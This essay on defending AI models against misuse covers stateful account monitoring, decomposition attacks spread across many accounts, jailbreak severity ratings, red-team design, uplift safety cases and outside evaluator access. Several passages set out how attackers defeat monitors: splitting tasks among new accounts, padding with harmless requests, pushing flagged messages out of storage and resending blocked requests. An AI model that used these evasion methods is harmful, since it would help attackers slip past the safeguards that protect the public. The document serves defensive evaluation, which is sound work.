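Stateful monitoring uses the history of an account, or of a group of accounts, as well as the current exchange. The simplest kind stores a running score for each account and no text. Suppose that one in ten requests from ordinary users concerns a sensitive subject, compared with one in five from an attacker. A single sensitive request only doubles the odds that an account belongs to an attacker. Each request on another subject multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.9, which lowers them slightly. After 200 requests, 40 of them sensitive, the odds have changed by a factor of

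2^40 × (0.8/0.9)^160 ≈ 7,200

If one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, an account with this history has about a 42% chance of belonging to one, even though none of its 200 requests would have justified a block on its own.

The attacker can avoid this by sending 20 requests from each of ten accounts. The factor for each account is then about 2.4, too small for anyone to notice. An attacker with one account can instead add 200 requests that match other users' typical mix, including 20 sensitive ones, which lowers the factor from 7,200 to about 5.

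The calculation also assumes that ordinary users are all alike. If half of a virologist's requests are sensitive, the same calculation makes her look far more suspicious than the attacker. To avoid accusing her, the developer has to find out who works in her field and use a different baseline for them.

A monitor that stores text lets a human or automated reviewer see whether the requests fit together into a plan. The text can also clear an innocent user, since a reviewer who has only a score can't check whether it is right. But the messages that look most suspicious may be the ones a user least wants a stranger to read, such as questions about drugs or a violent partner. Deleting the history after a month would protect users, but it would also let a patient attacker start over every month.

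Anthropic lists offline monitoring among Fable 5's safeguards, alongside filters, access controls and the model's own training. Offline monitoring generally means checking conversations after the user has received the answers, so the check can take longer and use a larger model, but it can't stop the user from seeing those answers.

### A benchmark with simulated users

Brown and colleagues designed *Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses* (BSD) to measure how much attackers gain by dividing a task and whether a monitor detects them. They wanted questions that weak models get wrong, that models with safety training refuse, and that a strong model could answer if it didn't refuse. GPT-4.1 rewrote existing multiple-choice questions to make them more dangerous, producing 4,800 candidates. After filtering, 50 biology questions remained, along with some on cybersecurity. An answer counts as correct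 if three strong models agreed on it, so the answer key may contain errors.

When Brown and colleagues asked GPT-5 the biology questions directly, it answered 1.3% of them correctly, mainly because it refused the rest. The best of four ordinary jailbreak methods raised this to 18.7%, and dividing the questions raised it to 50.6%. Some of these correct answers are guesses, since the questions are multiple choice.

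Dividing the task gave no such advantage on models that refuse less, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reached 82.0% with divided questions and 88.7% under the best jailbreaks. If this pattern holds for newer models, stricter refusals will lead more attackers to divide their tasks, and tests that use only jailbreaks will miss more of the remaining risk.

The researchers then tested whether monitors could distinguish harmful questions that had been divided into parts from divided questions that models normally answer. They measured this by AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

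| Monitor | One message at a time | Up to 30 stored messages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B, as released | 0.60 | Not reported |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, trained on examples of these attacks | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.71 | 0.86 |

Message history helped the larger model much more than the smaller one, which suggests that storing messages is of limited use unless the monitor can identify how they are related.

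Brown and colleagues first tried storing only a user's most recent messages, fewer than 100. An attacker could defeat this by sending enough harmless messages to push the harmful ones out. Their improved monitor gives every message a suspicion score and stores the 30 highest-scoring ones, however old they are. They tested it on simulated users with 10 to 400 messages each. It was more robust than the first design, but attackers could still raise its false positive rate considerably by mixing in many harmless messages.

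One possible reason is that a user's 30 most suspicious messages look worse the more messages the user has sent. Suppose a harmless user's scores follow a bell curve. After 40 messages, the 30 highest scores average about 0.4 standard deviations above that user's mean. After 400 messages, they average about 1.9 standard deviations above, although the user's behaviour hasn't changed. A developer could correct for this by comparing each user with others who have sent a similar number of messages.

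Even a monitor with an AUC of 0.86 would wrongly flag many users on a large service. If the scores of harmless and harmful users followed two bell curves with the same spread, the monitor would catch only about 21% of attackers at a false positive rate of 1%. With a million users, 100 of them attackers, it would flag about 21 attackers and 10,000 innocent people. If the company banned everyone flagged, nearly all the banned users would be innocent. If staff instead took ten minutes to review each account, they would need about 1,670 hours.

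These figures may not carry over to real traffic. The harmless users in the benchmark also asked about hazardous subjects, so they were harder to tell from attackers than most customers would be. But the trained Llama Guard had seen examples of the same kind of attack used in the test. All the results also assume that the company can trace every message to the right person.

### Accounts that a company cannot connect

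*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) drops that last assumption. It distinguishes requests that a service can link to one another from requests whose answers end up with the same person. For example, three accounts might each ask for one part of a harmful program. The accounts could belong to three programmers with separate projects or to one attacker who combines the answers on a home computer. If the messages, times and account details are the same in both cases, no monitor that relies on this information can tell them apart, however much computing power it has.

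Monitoring can still be useful. Sun and colleagues prove that, against an attacker who follows a fixed plan and never retries, the best possible trade-off depends on how harmless users ask for the same things. If those users have long-standing accounts and attackers use new ones, the monitor can block sensitive requests from new accounts while inconveniencing few people. Earlier stateful monitors did well in tests partly because they had access to all the requests whose answers the attacker combined.

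The trade-off becomes much worse when honest users also use new accounts. Suppose 30% of harmless requests for a certain kind of code come from new accounts, and the company will block at most 1% of all such harmless requests. It can block only one in 30 of the requests from new accounts. An attacker who needs four answers and uses new accounts would get all four about 87% of the time. If the attacker can resend each blocked request once, with the same independent chance of being blocked, this rises to about 99.6%.

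To test their theory, Sun and colleagues built 91 programming tasks that language models refuse when asked directly. The tasks need 365 separate pieces of functionality, about four each, all of which honest users also ask for. The researchers collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces. They tested ten monitoring policies, allowing each to block at most 1% of these requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. All ten, including one that had an exact list of which request supplied which piece, either failed to stop the attacks or blocked too many harmless requests.

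On kinds of task new to the monitors, at least 99% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and all by the second. In another comparison, an attacker who learned only from which requests the service allowed or blocked succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for an attacker who never adjusted.

The harmless requests in this benchmark are the hardest kind to distinguish from an attack, because they ask for exactly what the attacker needs. They may be rare in ordinary traffic. If they made up 1% of harmless requests, and a monitor blocked as much as the two limits allow, it would block about 0.5% of all harmless requests. A company might block more of these requests, which would improve its protection but turn away more of the specialists who send them. The benchmark also requires a decision before each answer, so it doesn't measure what investigators could work out later.

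Sun and colleagues conclude that a useful defence needs something other than the requests themselves. A company could link identities more reliably, make new accounts more expensive or control how people use the answers. Stronger identity checks reduce privacy and access, and people who lack accepted documents or have good reason to stay anonymous might lose the service altogether. Controlling how people use answers may be practical when an agent runs code on the company's own servers, but it is much harder once the user has copied the text.

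The cost of new accounts matters most for attacks that trigger many flags. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, found that automated querying could get past filters deployed by Anthropic and OpenAI. They used accounts exempt from bans, so the result applies to the filters without account enforcement. The researchers expect that repeated flags would probably get a standard account banned, and they call for monitoring across interactions because the querying triggers so many.

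Suppose an attack sets off 10,000 flags before it succeeds, and the company bans an account after ten flags. The attacker would need about 1,000 accounts, which would cost $5,000 at $5 each, and would have to keep the company from linking them. An attacker who needs only four harmless-looking answers, and sets off no flags, could get them through four accounts for $20. Exempting testers from bans hardly matters in a test of the second attack, but it removes what may be the main obstacle to the first. Exempt testers can partly make up for this by publishing the number of flags, so that others can estimate how many accounts the attack would have used.

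### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

Once someone finds a jailbreak, the developer has to decide how urgently to fix it. The Frontier Model Forum released the first version of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* compares it to CVSS, the scale that security teams use to rate software vulnerabilities. The framework covers only jailbreaks that help with cyber attacks and scores each one from 0 to 3 on four criteria.

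| Criterion | A score of 0 | A score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gains nothing beyond existing models and tools | The model is about as capable in cyber attacks as it would be without safeguards |
| Capability scope | The jailbreak works for one particular action or target | It works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyber attack without a redesign |
| Ease of deployment | A highly knowledgeable person has to steer it | A novice can use it with little effort to automate an attack |
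| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes a great deal of money, special access or specialised infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The first two criteria measure severity, and the other two measure likelihood. Together they give a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain counts most, and limits how much the other scores can change the result. For example, a jailbreak that gets a model to flood a website with traffic adds little capability if criminals already sell that service. A company should still deal with a jailbreak that scores 0, but through its ordinary policies and security ratings.

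Capability gain depends on what else is available at the time, so the same jailbreak can lose its severity without any change to the model. Anthropic illustrates this by applying an earlier draft scale of its own, which has similar criteria, to Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw before any other tool could do so would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

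Both scales handle exceptional cases in ways a simple average would not. On Anthropic's scale, the sum of the four scores sets a minimum, which reviewers can raise, for example, for a jailbreak that has no fix in sight or becomes more dangerous when combined with another known weakness. Anthropic also gives a lower score for capability gain when many of the model's answers are wrong and only an expert could pick out the useful ones.

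Neither set of criteria directly measures how likely a monitor is to catch the user, so a jailbreak that triggers a ban after three messages and one that triggers no alarm could receive the same rating. Special access does count towards the Forum's score for discovery, so a jailbreak that someone could find only through an account exempt from bans might score low. If the finder then published it, the score would rise to 3. A rating should therefore include its date and which accounts the testers used.

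The jailbreak severity scales also don't fit divided tasks well. A tester can reproduce a jailbreak, fix it and test again. When an attacker splits a task into four harmless questions and asks them through four accounts, each answer may be exactly what the developer wants the model to give, and there may be no single technique to rate. A company that ranked its work only by jailbreak severity could overlook this problem.

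Business Standard reports that the framework should help organisations decide which weaknesses to fix first. Gleave complains in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies listen to outside researchers but dispute the severity of what they report and decide for themselves when to update their safeguards. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many of these companies. The framework might settle some of these disputes by giving both sides the same criteria, although a high rating wouldn't by itself commit a company to a deadline. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the framework before then.

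### What incident reports leave out

Incident reports include only misuse that someone noticed. Attackers who use one account and ask for obviously harmful things are easier to notice than those who split a task across many accounts, so the reports probably understate the share of misuse that is split this way. A company might look at its own records, find mostly careless attackers, and wrongly conclude that it faces no other kind.

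Companies also choose which detected cases to publish. They have good reasons to withhold some, such as to protect an investigation or to avoid showing attackers how they were detected. But companies also look more vigilant when they report campaigns they stopped than when they report ones they missed. The Las Vegas case is unusual because the attack itself drew attention to how the man had used ChatGPT.

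Companies share some of the missing information privately. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page describes a March 2025 agreement under which member companies tell one another about jailbreaks, threat actors and dangerous capabilities. In testimony to a congressional subcommittee, the forum's director listed six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list does not include xAI, whose Grok 4.5 had the most universal jailbreaks in FAR.AI's test. Members may therefore know much more about misuse than the public does, while knowing less about what happens on other companies' systems.

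Reports seldom give total use, so readers can't turn a count of cases into a rate. If a company reports 20 cases one year and 40 the next, the rate of misuse may have doubled, or the number of users may have doubled while the rate stayed the same. The company may also have improved its monitoring and found more of the same amount of misuse. To tell these explanations apart, readers would need the number of active accounts, the number the company reviewed and the dates when it changed its monitoring.

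A company could estimate how many malicious accounts it has missed by comparing two ways of finding them. Ecologists estimate animal populations similarly, by marking the animals they catch and checking how many appear in a second catch. Suppose the company's monitor identifies 60 malicious accounts, tips from outsiders identify 40, and 12 accounts are on both lists. The monitor therefore found 30% of the accounts in the tips. If it also found 30% of all malicious accounts, there are about 200, of which about 112 are on neither list.

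This estimate assumes that the two methods find accounts independently. If careless attackers are more likely to appear on both lists, the true total is higher than 200, just as two filters that tend to miss the same attacks let through more than their separate miss rates suggest. The company could publish the three counts without describing any individual case. Information from other Forum members might provide the second list, as long as it didn't originally come from the company's own monitor.

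## How wider tests feed into an estimate of risk

A company that knows roughly how many malicious accounts it has missed still doesn't know how much harm they could do. To decide whether to release a model, a developer has to connect test results to expected harm. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows one way to do this for a hypothetical developer.

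A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is below a stated level. Here the developer argues that its assistant, with safeguards on, adds less than a set amount of expected harm, which it could measure in deaths or money. The attackers have little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if it lasts more than two weeks. In this model, safeguards reduce harm by using up attackers' time.

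### From harmful requests to a curve of effort

Experts first write a set of harmful requests that covers each stage of the route to harm, in the proportions a real attacker would need. The developer hides the set from the team that builds the safeguards, so that the team can't tune the safeguards to those requests. If some requests are too dangerous to show to testers, the developer can substitute safer ones but has to justify doing so.

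Secrecy already affects real test sets. To check a filter for nuclear questions, Anthropic ran hundreds of synthetic prompts through it and sent the results to the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which confirmed that the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic had built the filter from a list the government could share with it, so outsiders can't judge what the list leaves out.

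Red-teamers then try to get the information behind each request, using any wording and any number of conversations. A grader scores what they submit from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as an answer from the model without safeguards). The red-teamers see their scores and can try again, whereas a real novice might learn that an answer was wrong only when the work failed. This produces a curve for each red-teamer that shows how many requests that person had fulfilled after a given amount of time.

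Clymer and colleagues measure account bans separately, because testers who kept losing their accounts would spend less time looking for jailbreaks and the results would be noisier. In the main evaluation, the developer tells testers when it would have banned them and adds time to their record. Another team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account, and experts adjust that figure for illegal methods that testers can't use. The developer then combines the testers' curves and extends them into a trend line.

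An "uplift model" converts the trend line into harm:

expected harm per year = *a* × *D* × the average of *p*(*t*) over attackers

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the damage from a successful one, and *p*(*t*) is the chance that an attempt succeeds after time *t*. Experts estimate *p*(*t*) for attackers with no assistant and for attackers with an assistant that answers everything. The safeguards delay the second curve. If an attacker would make *Q* requests a day without safeguards, and evading them for *r* requests takes time *E*(*r*), then

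*p* with safeguards, at time *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) = *p* without safeguards, at time *r*/*Q*

In other words, an attacker who has obtained *r* answers has made the same progress in both cases, but took longer with the safeguards on. The assistant's uplift is the expected harm with the protected assistant minus the expected harm with no assistant. (The paper's formula for harm with no assistant contains the curve for an unprotected one, which its own definitions show to be a misprint.)

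### A calculation with invented figures

The paper gives no values for these quantities, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose attackers make 10 attempts a year, a success causes $1 billion of damage, and the developer will accept an uplift of $60 million a year. Suppose also that, without safeguards, an attacker makes two requests per working day.

Evading the safeguards takes testers 0.7 days per request. They would also lose an account every ten requests, and a new one takes three days to obtain, which adds 0.3 days per request. Each request therefore takes 1.5 days instead of 0.5, so an attacker needs 18 weeks to make the progress that would take six weeks without safeguards.

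| Time the attacker spends | Share of attackers | Success with no assistant | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 60% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 18 weeks | 30% | 0.5% | 5% | 1% |
| 54 weeks | 10% | 2% | 20% | 5% |
| Average | | 0.41% | 4.1% | 0.92% |
| Expected harm per year | | $41 million | $410 million | $92 million |

The 0.2% in the last column is the chance of success after two weeks without safeguards. Safeguards reduce the uplift from $369 million to $51 million, so the developer can release the assistant.

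That conclusion depends heavily on the number of attempts, which experts can only guess. A range of 3 to 30 attempts a year gives an uplift of $15 million to $153 million. The safeguards remove 86% of the uplift whatever the values of *a* and *D*, so the percentage is more reliable than the dollar figure. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and argue that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. The estimate is more helpful if the developer publishes the range as well as the $51 million figure.

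Red-teaming can't provide the baseline for attackers with no assistant. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that these exercises end once harmful content appears and rarely measure what motivated people could do with ordinary tools such as web search. Human uplift trials do measure this, by comparing people who have access to a model with a control group who don't, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes. Trials can only use tasks that are safe to give to volunteers, so experts still have to judge how far the results apply to real attacks.

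The formula can also produce a negative uplift. If evading the safeguards took five days per request, it would give attackers with the assistant a lower chance of success than attackers without it, because of the time lost. Some people may persist and lose that time, but others would give up on the assistant. A cautious developer should therefore use the higher of the two probabilities at each point in time.

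### Whether hired testers represent attackers

The safety case requires testers who are, on average, more competent than novice attackers and have at least the same resources and information. Clymer and colleagues would hire contractors with a record of evading safeguards, pay them bonuses for raising the estimated risk, and drop those who do much worse than the rest. Testers shouldn't own equity in the company, because they would gain from a release. A public bounty brings in people with different ideas.

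Averaging results across testers can hide the effect of the fastest one. Suppose nine of ten testers need one day per request, including the time for bans, and the tenth needs a tenth of a day. If attackers are divided the same way, the uplift in the example rises from $51 million to about $75 million, which is above the limit. If the fastest tester's method became public and everyone could work at that pace, the uplift would be about $290 million. These calculations, and the later ones, use straight lines between the known points on the success curve. Clymer and colleagues keep a separate curve for each tester, so their method can show the fastest tester's effect if the developer doesn't average the curves too early.

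*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) treats attack success rates as estimates of a quantity defined by a probabilistic threat model. A success rate for "attackers" means little until someone specifies how common each kind of attacker is, and a red team of ten skilled contractors doesn't provide those proportions.

Attackers may also greatly outnumber testers. If ten people search full time for eight weeks and find no universal jailbreak, the zero-failure bound implies that finding one takes at least about 27 person-weeks on average. But 1,000 outsiders could put in that much work in about an hour. The true average may be far higher, but the test can't rule out an average this low. Clymer and colleagues therefore propose continuing to test after release and letting the red team search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets, as attackers could.

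### Extending the curves and combining the parts

Tests usually end long before the attacks they represent would. In eight weeks, a tester who needs 0.7 days per request fulfils about 57 requests. An attacker who works for 54 weeks at 1.5 days per request makes 180. The estimate for the most persistent attackers therefore relies on a part of the curve that nobody observed. In the example, these attackers account for more than half of the expected harm.

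The trend could underestimate or overestimate how long later requests will take. Testers can choose the easiest requests first, so later ones may take longer than the curve suggests. But a tester who finds a universal jailbreak in the ninth week could fulfil all the remaining requests within days, and no smooth curve through the first eight weeks would predict this. Clymer and colleagues recognise that extrapolation is difficult. They recommend continuous testing, in which some testers search for months, and more cautious extrapolation for developers who test only periodically.

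AISI defends separate tests on the grounds that evaluating everything at once is often impractical, but adding the results for bans to those for the other safeguards creates another problem. In the example, the decision depends on the ban, even though it accounts for only 0.3 of the 1.5 days per request. If attackers could get new accounts instantly, the uplift would be about $91 million.

The calculation also assumes that the person who uses a jailbreak is the one who faces bans for developing it. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that, by the end of several months of joint testing, finding a universal attack on its biology safeguards set off a large number of moderation flags. OpenAI concludes that its monitoring would probably have caught a malicious user who tried to develop one. That's a good reason to expect malicious users to find fewer jailbreaks, but someone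 who copies a finished one might set off few flags. The developer should therefore measure the flags set off by finding a jailbreak separately from those set off by using it.

Separate estimates can also miss attacks that combine weaknesses. When CAISI tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent in 2025, it found two software vulnerabilities that at first seemed useless because of the product's other protections. Combined with an attack on the AI agent itself, they produced an attack that worked about half the time. Testing the software alone would have made the flaws look harmless. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day.

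Some of the model's omissions make it more cautious. For example, it counts only the time attackers lose to safeguards, so its risk estimate isn't lowered to account for attackers who give up because they fear arrest. The assumption about daily requests makes the model less cautious. Clymer and colleagues suppose that a novice can't benefit from more than a fixed number of answers each day, and in their example the developer patches known weaknesses after every three answers a tester obtains. If a jailbreak works for one afternoon, a real attacker could collect fifty answers and read them later. Their assumption is more plausible for troubleshooting, where the attacker doesn't know the next question until something goes wrong.

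### When a new jailbreak appears

A universal jailbreak that takes no effort to use would reduce the evasion time to zero. In the example, the uplift would eventually return to $369 million, more than six times the limit. This would take time, because attackers would still need weeks or months to finish.

Clymer and colleagues simulated this delay. In their simulation, attempts begin at random times, the safeguards suddenly fail, and attackers who are partway through continue at the faster pace. With the settings they chose, the risk took three months to pass the threshold. Their hypothetical developer promises to correct a dangerous deployment within one month, by restricting access if necessary, so it would act in time.

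The month has to include the time it takes to notice the jailbreak. If attackers share one privately for two months and the developer then takes another month to respond, the delay uses up the three months. The simulation also assumes that a jailbreak doesn't change how many people try. A widely publicised one would probably attract more, and twice as many attempts would double the expected harm.

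The paper does not settle how to handle faster harms, such as a cyber attack that takes two days and would be over long before a one-month deadline. Clymer and colleagues also warn that a harm with many routes is difficult to represent with one set of requests. In that case, a developer could test the easiest routes, or those closest to harmless work, and argue that anyone who fails at these would fail at the others.

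### Why give evaluators more than attackers have

Testers can find more weaknesses in a given time if they can see why an attack failed. OpenAI gave AISI access to models that don't refuse, prototypes of its biology safeguards, its internal policies and its safety monitor's reasoning. It also switched off bans and some safeguards on request. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, including several about configurations that let harmful content through without triggering moderation.

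Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar access, including filter scores and model versions ranging from no safeguards to all of them. It says that design documents helped testers focus on the most promising areas. One of the testers' findings led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards rather than fix a single weakness.

A common objection to such tests is that their results are unrealistic. OpenAI says real attackers would lack these resources and would find some failures much harder to discover. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows that a test's value as evidence depends on how well it distinguishes safe systems from unsafe ones, not on how often attacks succeed.

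Suppose a tester with every advantage breaks 99% of inadequate systems and 90% of adequate ones. A success then multiplies the odds that a system is inadequate by only 1.1, but a failure multiplies the odds that it is adequate by ten. A tester with an ordinary account might break 80% of inadequate systems and 20% of adequate ones, so either result would shift the odds by a factor of four. An evaluator therefore learns more from using both kinds of tester than from either alone.

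Security is a more serious objection. An evaluator who can inspect filters may learn how to defeat them, and could leak the method or misuse a model that doesn't refuse. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, consider such leaks unlikely and recommend precautions from other industries, such as temporary accounts, records of everything a tester opens, and rooms where visitors can read documents but not remove them. They argue that companies can probably manage the risks, but don't test this. The precautions also take staff time that a small developer may not have.

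Charnock and colleagues call access black-box if the evaluator can test with the filters switched off, grey-box if it can see the filters' responses, and white-box if it can test the filters directly. An evaluator should therefore list exactly what it needs when it asks for access.

### What outside evaluators get now

At the start of 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that outsiders often had only black-box access, granted at the developer's discretion. Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

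Some access has become much deeper since then. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question.

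METR still can't see customer data, which limits what it could learn about account monitoring on real traffic. SecureBio is the organisation closest to the misuse question, since it is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's risk report, but it has narrower access than METR and needs approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors can see source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the evaluation. The initial work focuses on whether models behave as intended during training and internal use, so it may reveal little about how well the public product resists malicious customers.

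Critics say OpenAI has promised more than it delivered. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI often approves the research teams' members and chooses which staff they can speak to.

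Publication terms also matter, because redactions can remove evidence that a risk estimate relies on. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's account of its agreement with OpenAI. Under the agreement, OpenAI can request redactions of confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions limit its conclusions. In a safety case, that explanation should state which step in the argument lost its evidence. A reader can use an effort curve without seeing the attacks, but needs to know how many testers took part.

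### A wider evaluation for one assistant

Suppose a company plans to release a chat assistant that helps scientists with laboratory work. The assistant declines some requests, has input and output filters, and sends suspicious accounts to a monitor that can ban them. The company wants to know whether the assistant would help a novice produce a known pathogen, and it uses the same $60 million limit as before. The cut-offs in the table are invented, and a real developer would have to derive them from its own threat model.

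| Test | Simplification it checks | Extra access or cost | Figure to report | Result that would change the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plot filter scores for harmless, harmful and attacked requests | One catch rate describes a filter | Filter scores | Both error rates now, and the catch rate if harmful scores fell by one standard deviation | The catch rate would fall below 50%: retrain the filter |
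| Send each of 100 harmful requests 100 times | A request always gets the same result | 10,000 queries, and people to check the successes | Share of requests answered after 1, 10 and 100 attempts | More than 5% after 100 attempts: limit retries and retest |
| Run both filters on every request, even after a block | Filters fail independently | A way to run each filter alone | Share of requests that both miss | More than half of the better filter's misses: replace the other filter |
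| Have ten people attack the whole system for eight weeks | Attackers use known methods | About $480,000 in wages at $150 an hour | An effort curve for each tester | Uplift above $60 million: delay the release |
| Divide whole tasks among 20 accounts, with bans on | Each request stands alone | Accounts that the monitor treats as ordinary | Tasks completed, with the accounts and days used | More than one task in ten: require identity checks for advanced biology |
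| Try to replace banned accounts | A ban ends the attack | A separate team and legal advice | Days and dollars per new account | Less than about 2.2 days: strengthen the identity checks |
| Send harmless requests from the public and from biologists | One false positive rate suits everyone | About 4,000 requests, some written by biologists | Refusals by group and by safeguard | More than 5% for biologists: offer vetted access |

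In the worked example, with ten requests per ban, replacing an account in less than 2.2 days would bring the total evasion time below 0.92 days per request and the uplift above $60 million. This limit therefore depends on how quickly the main red team works, and the company should recalculate it once the red team's test is complete.

The company should run the filter tests before it hires the red team. The tests take days and may reveal a fault that would otherwise take up weeks of expensive work.

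Five of the ten red-teamers would get filter scores, design documents and the ability to switch safeguards off, and the other five would use ordinary accounts. If the uplift stays below the limit even with the privileged testers' curves, the company has a strong case for release. If it stays below the limit only with the ordinary testers' curves, the case depends on attackers not learning what the privileged testers knew, and the company should protect that information and plan for a leak.

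In the test with 20 accounts, the staff who run the monitor shouldn't know which accounts belong to testers. One senior person should know, so that nobody reports a tester to the police. Each task should also have a harmless version, in which unconnected users ask for the same pieces, to show how many innocent people the monitor would flag.

### False refusals and retesting after updates

The company should measure false refusals on the assembled system, since safeguards together can cause refusals that none causes alone. It should also report the rate for biologists separately, because frequent refusals of these users, the assistant's most expert, may barely change the overall rate. If biologists send 1% of harmless requests, and the system refuses 30% of theirs but 1% of everyone else's, the overall rate is only about 1.3%.

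Loosening the filter for everyone would help both the biologists and the attackers. Anthropic gives some users access to models whose output its filters don't restrict. If the company in the example did this, it would have to repeat the account tests for vetted users, because their accounts would be worth much more to an attacker.

Small changes in the false refusal rate are hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 3%, the company would need about 3,800 harmless requests for each version of the filter if it drew new ones each time. It would usually need fewer if it sent the same requests to both versions, because most verdicts won't change. The company should still replace some requests regularly, so that developers don't tune the filter to a fixed list.

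Every update to the model, a filter, a threshold or the product's configuration should trigger a rerun of the fixed tests, including all the jailbreaks found so far. Configuration is included because AISI found configuration faults in OpenAI's product. A new model or a redesigned filter would need another full red-teaming exercise, since the old effort curves were measured on the previous system.

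The company must also watch for changes it didn't make. Anthropic's 2025 plan for its stricter safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse includes offline monitoring, a bug bounty, threat intelligence and rapid response. These could supply the continuous evidence Clymer and colleagues want. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* takes a similar approach to outside review, assessing whole companies at regular intervals instead of waiting for a release.

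When someone reports a new jailbreak, the company should measure how long the jailbreak takes to use and how many flags it sets off, then put those figures into the uplift model. If the result is above $60 million, the deadline for a fix depends on how long an attack takes. The company should also rerun the harmless requests on the fixed version, because a hurried patch can easily block a biologist's ordinary questions.
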